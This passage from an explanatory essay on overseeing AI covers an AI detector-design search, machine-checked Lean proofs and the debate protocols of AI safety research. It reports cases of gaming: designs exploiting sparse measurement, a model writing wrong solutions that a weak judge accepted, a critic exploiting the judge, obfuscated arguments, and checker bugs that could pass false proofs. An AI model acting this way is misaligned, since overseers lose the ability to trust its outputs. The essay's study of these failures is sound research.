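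The program began with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that had hundreds of adjustable numbers. Changing these numbers could turn one layout into another, because making a mirror fully transparent, for example, is the same as removing it. The program simulated each detector, adjusted the numbers to make it more sensitive, and repeated this from thousands of starting points. For comparison, the researchers used a computer to tune the design of Voyager, LIGO's planned successor, for each type of signal.

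By the paper's main count, 50 of the program's designs outperformed the tuned Voyager, though the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 59. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager.

Krenn and colleagues studied several of the best designs and fully explained three. They removed parts one at a time, left out those that made little difference, and worked out what the remaining parts did. All three designs send laser light into the arms from an unusual place. In the design for exploding stars, light pushes on mirrors that weigh only ten grams, and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. This is a more general form of a technique that physicists already knew. The researchers call the neutron-star design the least intuitive of the three, and the version simple enough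 to explain is only half as sensitive as the original.

The explanations also had a practical use. The new layout seemed to need two almost perfectly synchronized lasers, which may be beyond current technology. Once the researchers understood what the lasers were for, they saw that splitting the beam of a single laser would also work.

The program also exploited gaps in its instructions. When the researchers measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, it produced designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies. They fixed this by measuring at 100 frequencies. Later they found that heat, which the program hadn't taken into account, would cause unacceptable noise in the simplified designs, so they had to adjust them again. All the gains come from simulations, and a real detector might reveal further gaps.

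### What an overseer of live decisions lacks

Each of these results has support that doesn't depend on trusting the system that suggested it. Mathematicians have a proof, and the mugshot study has an experiment and cases set aside for testing. The detector designs have a simulator built on well-understood physics, which is weaker support than a working detector would be.

Someone overseeing a model that makes decisions about people may have nothing comparable, partly because the decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Ludwig and Mullainathan had this problem in the mugshot study when they asked whether judges were right to be influenced by faces. They had records of new arrests only for the defendants whom judges had released, and judges had jailed 23 per cent. They calculated that to justify the judges' decisions,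 faces would have to be nearly five times as informative about the risk of a new arrest among jailed defendants as among released ones. They found that implausible and tentatively concluded that the judges were making mistakes, but nobody can check this directly.

An overseer also has less time than a scientist. The search for detectors used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, and understanding the results took further work, while a hearing on whether to jail someone often lasts a few minutes.

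Scientists can also drop a lead that goes nowhere. Some mathematicians lost a little time to the false guess about knots, and a detector design that nobody understands can stay in a public collection until someone does. A judge, however, must still decide a defendant's case. If a risk score rates a man as dangerous because of a strange factor, the judge may jail him by relying on that factor or release him by ignoring it, and either could be a serious mistake. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes call for both stronger outside evidence about a model and more openness about how it works. If she is right, live decisions need more of both than most research does, but they usually get less.

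King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that science has another advantage because "nature is honest". A knot's signature doesn't change in response to a mathematician's attempts to predict it. But borrowers can change their behaviour once they learn what a lender's model rewards, and an AI system might give misleading reasons for its own decisions.

These disadvantages are smaller for an overseer who reviews past decisions. The mugshot study was itself a form of oversight, of judges whose reasons were as hard to inspect as a network's. The researchers had years of completed cases, could take as long as they needed, and could abandon any idea that failed. An auditor could use the same procedure on a lender's model, with the added advantage of being able to rerun the model with altered inputs.

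Such a review can show that a factor matters across thousands of decisions, but it may reveal very little about any one of them. Grooming and heavy-facedness together explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in judges' decisions. A defendant who looked scruffy in court could cite the study as evidence that judges respond to appearance, but couldn't use it to show that his appearance was why he went to jail.

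## Proofs that are machine-checked but not understood

Mathematicians can read the proof of the theorem about knots. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of a much more famous statement. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Nobody could follow it from beginning to end, but about a day later the communities that maintain the software for checking such proofs announced that they had full confidence in it.

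The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which assigns numbers to points on a plane and encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every point where the function equals zero lies on one particular line, apart from a known series of exceptions.

Thousands of published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, in which he admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Instead of a paper, he released 175,187 files of code for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a formally written proof follows from the rules. The files contain about 17 million lines and no comments. They also prove a similar statement about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

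Reports of the proof's length differ, mostly because they refer to different documents. Alpöge and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) mistakenly gives that figure as the length of the Lean code. The versions of 164 and 265 pages are drafts of a guide by another mathematician, Michael Rubinstein. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that a 940-page draft is a separate attempt by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in that draft within hours.

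### How a program can check what nobody has read

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof from the mathematician David Hilbert that is about a hundred years old. A proof is a list of statements. Each one must either be an axiom, which is a starting assumption, or follow from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". For example:

1. 12 is a multiple of 4.
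2. If 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even.
3. 12 is even.

A program can check line 3 by matching symbols. The check doesn't depend on what "even" means, so the program would accept the same pattern with nonsense words. In a complete proof, lines 1 and 2 would need their own derivations from the axioms. Lean's logic is richer than Hilbert's, but the kernel, a small program at Lean's centre, does essentially this kind of matching.

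Length is therefore a much smaller problem for a checker than for a reader. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, exported the complete proof as a file of about 62 gigabytes. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that one checker processed it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. The check is also the same whether a step came from a mathematician, an AI model or a lucky guess.

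People still have to trust the formal statement, the axioms and the checking program. A fault in any of these could make a worthless proof look sound.

### Proving the right statement

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, shows how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Buzzard writes a version in Lean for natural numbers that looks right at first glance, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it because it is false. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it will have a valid proof even though it isn't the intended theorem.

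For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement fits on one line. In words, it is:

> For every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0 and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

This line was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Somebody still had to confirm that Alpöge's files prove this statement and not one with altered definitions. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's files and reported a match.

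In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have left the catalogue incomplete and the theorem false. But it means that people rely on the proof to trust the statement, as well as relying on the statement to know what was proved.

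A checked proof can also accompany a paper without supporting its main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that October, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, describe a similar gap between a formal proof and the written proof that accompanies it. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not correspond to the written proof. The mismatch doesn't undermine the formal theorem, but someone who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true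 may be studying an argument that no one has checked.

### Assuming too much

An axiom needs no proof, so someone could cheat by adding "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom, or by leaving in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. Both tricks are easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on. Sutherland's list for the Riemann hypothesis contains only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians use routinely. Roughly, they allow people to treat statements that imply each other as equal, to pick a member from any collection that isn't empty, and to group related objects and treat them as one object.

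In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, on the small website Go Check Yourself, Sonny compares such tricks by building seven tiny files, each of which produces Lean's message that the build was successful. One file uses no trick. Listing the assumptions exposes two of the others, and running the kernel again exposes a file that had skipped it. The remaining three tamper with definitions or types and pass every automatic check, including one by a separate program, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice the tampering.

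### When the checker is wrong

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it, but it did not disprove the conjecture.

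*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains a fault in Lean's kernel. Lean gives every expression a type, such as "whole number", and the kernel should reject any expression whose type is wrong for its place. When certain definitions were nested inside others, the kernel dropped part of an expression before checking it. Someone could put an expression of the wrong type in the dropped part and derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the fault to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the fault.

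Nanoda accepted the false proof because of a different bug, which its developer had already fixed. The proof had to exploit both bugs at once. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival system, argues that Lean's kernel is too complicated because it has built-in rules for things that other systems derive from a few simple axioms. The location of the bug supports him. He also doubts the value of independent checkers, since he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a system's own kernel. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that a search with an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

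Still, the Collatz case shows why adding checkers gives less protection than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one flawed proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated. Only one flawed proof in a million would pass both. But an AI system that could test a million different attempts against both checkers would, on average, find about one that passed. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring about current agents, but an overseer would not want to depend on it.

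A checker without such faults gives better protection. Breitner supervised Claude in writing one, called con-leche, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still make it fail, so he also had an AI translate it into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that both versions now come with Lean, and that a single command runs them alongside Lean's own kernel, nanoda, and one other checker.

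These checks are partly circular, because Claude helped write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and con-leche, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. For someone who distrusts Claude and the official kernel, con-leche's approval is weaker evidence than the label "verified" suggests. However, nanoda, which a person wrote in a different programming language, also accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof, and dozens of people compiled the files themselves and got the same result.

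The checks also ran on an exported copy of the proof, which couldn't run any hidden code. This was a sensible precaution, because the Riemann proof used a version of Lean affected by a bug outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) had shown in September that this bug could make a nonsensical proof appear with a tick beside it. A hidden fault could still conceivably make every checker accept a wrong proof, but that possibility is a very poor reason to doubt the theorem.

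### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

After the announcement, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians made a milder form of this complaint in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them.

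In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. Until then, a mathematician could go through a proof step by step and see that it worked. Nobody could do that with the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence that the computer was reliable. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. He thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have much better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

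Paul Teller argued in 1980 that surveying a proof is only a way to check it. On his view, an argument is a proof if its conclusion follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone can take it all in, so Lean is simply a better way to check. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) disagree and argue that a proof must give people insight, though Duede's account of scientific discovery required only separate evidence.

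Teller seems right about whether people should believe the theorem. Human readers make mistakes too, and three of OpenAI's papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error. But the new case is more extreme than the one that worried Tymoczko. Appel and Haken understood their strategy and could explain why dealing with those arrangements would settle the question. At first, no one could fully explain why Alpöge's proof works.

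The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could take responsibility for the proof, understand it, or be fully certain that it was correct. Machine checks largely resolved the last objection within a day, but they don't resolve the first two or address the association's concern that AI companies are gaining control of the tools of research. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, but very few people could have produced the proof.

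Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, makes a more practical case for understanding. People who lack the relevant understanding often can't work out what they need to know, so asking mathematicians for answers and ignoring the reasons often won't work. A checker can't help them work out what to ask, because it starts from a statement that someone has already chosen.

### Digesting the proof

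The mathematician Terence Tao has called for more "proof digestion", the work of turning a correct proof into ideas that people can explain and reuse. In October, Radar Digital's *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI* reported his concern that proofs were arriving faster than people could understand them, and his view that mathematicians should change how they evaluate and publish discoveries. A system that rewards only the first proof gives young researchers little reason to spend years on digestion.

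The Riemann proof has at least attracted many people willing to do this work. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted this version. A more readable edition is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

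The outline of the proof is now fairly clear. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, with a real part of 0.6, certain sums over the primes up to x would repeatedly reach roughly the size of x^0.6. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes how the proof constructs combinations of such sums that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) over long stretches, for ε as small as one likes. With ε = 0.001, the bound is x^0.509, so the zero can't exist. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left of the line.

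The hard part is establishing that limit, which requires long chains of "theta lifts" that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge credits this idea to Claude. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the limit to 13 simpler claims but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. So within two weeks, people could explain why the limit would settle the question, but not yet why the limit holds.

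The files cover the zeta function and one family of related functions, and mathematicians believe that similar statements hold for many others. Someone who understood the limit could tell which of these the method might work for, but the checkers can only test a proof once someone has written it.

### Why checking was enough

Mathematicians didn't need to understand the proof here because they could state exactly what they wanted proved. Once they had agreed on the formal statement in Mathlib, any valid derivation of it was enough. They also didn't have to ask whether the basis of the result was acceptable, since a strange step in a proof doesn't treat anyone unfairly. An overseer can therefore use a proof checker to catch a stronger system's errors without predicting the system's behaviour or following its reasoning.

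For software, too, it can sometimes be enough to know that a proof exists. Langley (2026) notes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement about a program is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this work, and engineers wouldn't have to read the proofs.

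The engineer would still have to get the statement right. Take a program that compresses files. An obvious requirement is that unpacking a packed file gives back the original:

unpack(pack(x)) = x for every file x.

A compression program can be proved to recover every file exactly and still be useless, because a program that leaves files unchanged also meets that requirement. Requiring the packed file to always be smaller doesn't help, because no method can shrink every file and still recover them all. A sensible engineer would prove that the program recovers every file and measure how much space it saves on ordinary ones. The program that designed gravitational-wave detectors exploited the same kind of gap between the stated requirement and what people wanted.

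A machine-checked proof can't by itself establish the most important requirement for a medical decision. A hospital might want a system that sends pneumonia patients home only if they would survive there. Proving that the system does this would require axioms about how the disease progresses in each patient. Those axioms would be medical hypotheses, and a checker can test only what follows from them, not whether they are true.

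The hospital could prove narrower statements about the model itself, such as that adding asthma to a patient's record never lowers the predicted risk. Trying to prove this would have revealed the asthma mistake, but for skin cancer nobody knows which way the requirement should go.

On policy questions, people also disagree about the goal. Suppose a government asks an AI system for a tax plan that reduces poverty without discouraging work too much. Before anyone could prove that a plan succeeds, the government would have to define poverty and decide how much lost work is acceptable for each person helped. The system could then meet the definition with a plan that moves a million people from just below the poverty line to just above it and gives the poorest nothing. Even if the proof were correct, the poorest would have good reason to object to the definition. Researchers have tried to extend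 step-by-step checking to such questions, most notably through debate, but in a debate a judge has to do some of the checking that Lean does for a proof.

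## Debate: having a weaker judge follow one disputed step at a time

Suppose two copies of an AI system argue about the tax plan, and one of them objects that the poorest get nothing. An official can look up the poorest group in the figures and decide whether the objection matters, even if that official could never have designed the plan and might not have noticed the flaw.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model said the most useful true things. One side's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only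 experiments can confirm this.

A debater needs to show only one flaw in the other side's case to win, so a debate can follow a single line of argument. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes two weeks. The judge now has to check only how long a passport takes, rather than compare everything about the two destinations.

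Go is another example. If AlphaZero recommends a move in Go, only a player of similar strength can tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply it can find, the first can answer that, and so on until the game ends. Even a novice can then see which copy has the higher score. This would give the novice evidence that a move such as AlphaGo's 37th was good, but the novice still wouldn't understand why.

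### From 1,024 steps to one

Suppose Alice claims that a calculation with 1,024 steps gives a certain result, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice first states what the calculation produced after step 512. If Bob thinks her final result is wrong, he says which half contains a mistake. Alice then states the result at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. The disputed part shrinks to 512 steps, then 256, and after ten rounds it is a single step, which the judge checks. A calculation with about a million steps would need only 20 rounds.

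If Alice's result is wrong, at least one of the two halves contains a mistake, so Bob can always trace it to a single step. If her result is right and she reports every midpoint correctly, any step Bob reaches will pass.

Irving and colleagues use the theory of computation to show how far this could go in principle. A judge working alone can answer only questions that a quick calculation settles. With one helper, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, like a sudoku. With two opponents taking turns, the judge can handle questions of the form

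there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) is true.

Here q is the question, Alice chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, Bob chooses the others, and H is the judge's quick check at the end. Whether the first player can force a win in a board game is a question of the same form. The questions that such debates can settle make up a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. "Quick" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

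The judge may not need to read much of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that, for all these questions, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling the length therefore adds a roughly fixed amount of reading.

The judge can sometimes rule on a step without knowing what its words mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute in advanced algebra where both sides agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. If Alice then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never heard of functors can see that she is wrong, much as a proof checker matches symbols. Irving and colleagues admit that debate is much harder when nobody can reduce a question's concepts to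 rules like these.

The theorem also assumes that both sides play perfectly, so Bob must always know which half of the calculation contains the mistake, however long it would take to find out.

### Errors that neither side can find

This assumption mattered a great deal when people tried debating. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments from 2020 in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The researchers changed the rules to stop debaters from being evasive or shifting the meaning of their words, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

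They give a method for building such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true and that neither side can settle. She then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob can't tell which. Whichever one he challenges, she splits it the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds of splitting every claim, her argument would rest on 1,024 claims, only one of them false. Bob has to guess at each split, so his chance of reaching the false one is 1 in 1,024. Ten rounds were enough to find the error in the calculation, but here they almost always end at a true claim, and the judge rules for Alice.

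Long arguments can have this problem even when nobody sets out to deceive. Suppose an argument needs all 1,000 of its independent steps to be right, and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be right. The chance that the whole argument is right is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. An honest opponent should doubt the conclusion but has no particular step to attack, because each one is almost certainly right. If exactly one step is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

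The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because a sound one can look much the same. A dishonest opponent can also claim there must be a mistake somewhere. Sometimes the honest side can explain why a mistake would be easy to find if there were one, but Barnes and Christiano found physics arguments where they saw no way to do this. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for a single flaw or would still hold despite a few.

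### Two repairs and what they assume

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, respond by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so she can no longer invent new claims as she goes. Bob, a machine with time to check all 1,000 steps, points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step. For arguments that depend on uncertain judgements, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which Alice gives a probability for each next step and Bob can stop the debate to dispute one.

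Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements also stays fixed however long the argument is. Their example is a legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would need to read only a few sentences to give the model feedback on the whole document.

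This works only if the model can write down a complete argument that people could judge, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning that is short for an AI system may be impossibly long in a form that people can judge. For example, if the AI took 10,000 steps and the human version required the cube of that number, the human version would have a trillion steps.

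*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that avoids writing everything out. Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that claim. At the end, a human judgement shows who was right.

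A simplified round shows why hiding an error no longer helps Alice. Suppose she has split a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. If the part is true, she gains 0.1, the difference between his estimate and certainty. If it is false, she loses 0.9. Nine of the ten parts are true, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She could do better only if she knew which part was false, and challenging Bob's estimate of that part would expose the flaw in her own argument.

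This method can fail when small doubts about the steps undermine an honest argument. If a true conclusion needs 1,000 steps, Bob can give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true and still doubt the conclusion, while an honest Alice gains only 0.001 by showing that a step is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable. This means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ.

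They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. To remove the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, and this makes ρ equal to 4. For a chain that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ would be 1,000. (The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper led to an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed.)

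The protocol also assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up. When either assumption fails, the protocol tends to reject her true argument, but this is the safer kind of failure because Bob can still win on average against false ones. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

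In the first attempt to train models with this protocol, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used two copies of a very small language model, with about a billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. Training led the models to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or to settle into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that scale isn't the only problem, because training may not find the strategies that win in theory. They may be right, but results from a single small model are weak evidence, since a model that does poorly at breaking a claim into sensible parts can't really test the theory.

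### Debate with human and machine judges

The 2018 proposal included only a toy experiment. A small network had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player each committed to an answer and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. Neither player could lie about what a pixel showed, which made the task much easier than a debate in words.

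Two 2024 studies of debate between language models got different results. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate made the judge more accurate when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on other tasks, including ones where the judge could see everything, and found smaller gains or none. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. That is a weaker form of help than making sense of evidence the judge already has. Also in 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters.

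The largest of the recent experiments with people is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It had 507 human participants and covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which might be false. These are some of the results:

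| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly improved people's accuracy, but they started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and a single judge ended only slightly above it. An overseer who is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time can't safely approve anything important. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their own statistical test doesn't support this (p = 1.0).

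Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. They tried five pairs of models and scored the judges by giving equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

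Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a useful critic might supply an input on which a program gives the wrong output, and the judge could trace what happens. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked much less once a critic had joined in, and treated the objection as one more opinion. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so most of the benefit came from a single objection that the judge could test. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and reported that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

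These experiments used models that were already trained, whereas the original proposal was to use debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarded only by the approval of a weaker Gemini model acting as judge. Without a critic, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic that won by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

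At its peak, the model trained with debate solved 74.7 per cent of new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for the model trained without a critic and 77.3 per cent for the one rewarded using the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two. It probably matters more that accuracy stayed at its peak than that the peak was slightly higher, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

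However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words, but they note that the limit can keep the critic from explaining a real flaw properly. They think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge unless researchers restrict the players.

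### Solutions written to be checked

Researchers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow, instead of adding an opponent. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct became less accurate as this training went on.

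The researchers then trained three roles against each other. A small checker learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A "helpful" solver was rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a "sneaky" solver was rewarded for incorrect solutions that it accepted. Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool, and people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solver's work. The improvement in people's judgments is encouraging because nobody had trained the solver on human reactions.

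Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the clearer solutions at about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. It would be a large loss for an overseer to accept, although a wrong answer that people can catch may do less harm than one they can't.

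Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same answer. In their experiment, with smaller models, the solver alone was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent. A single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way scored 22.3 per cent. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

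Even if people understand the rewritten solution, it may not be a faithful explanation of how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, and describe legibility as a way to check whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the model found it. That is enough for a maths problem, but it doesn't tell a loan applicant why the lender refused her.

### When the right answer has no argument behind it

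Every task in these experiments had answers that someone could defend in words or check with a program. Much of what a network has learned may be impossible to defend or check in these ways. Barnes and Christiano say that debate suits knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, as opposed to knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. Human experts have the same difficulty. A physicist may rightly distrust an approach because similar ones have usually turned out messy, but she can't prove this to a judge who hasn't worked through similar problems.

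In the retinal photograph example, a clear but false answer could win. Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate whether a retina belongs to a man or a woman. Bob says that women's optic discs tend to be more oval, that this disc is oval, and that the patient is therefore probably a woman. His first two statements are true, and a judge can check both. Alice has learned to recognise the overall pattern and correctly says that the patient is a man. But she can't say what she sees, and Bob's argument has no false step for her to attack, so a sensible judge would side with Bob.

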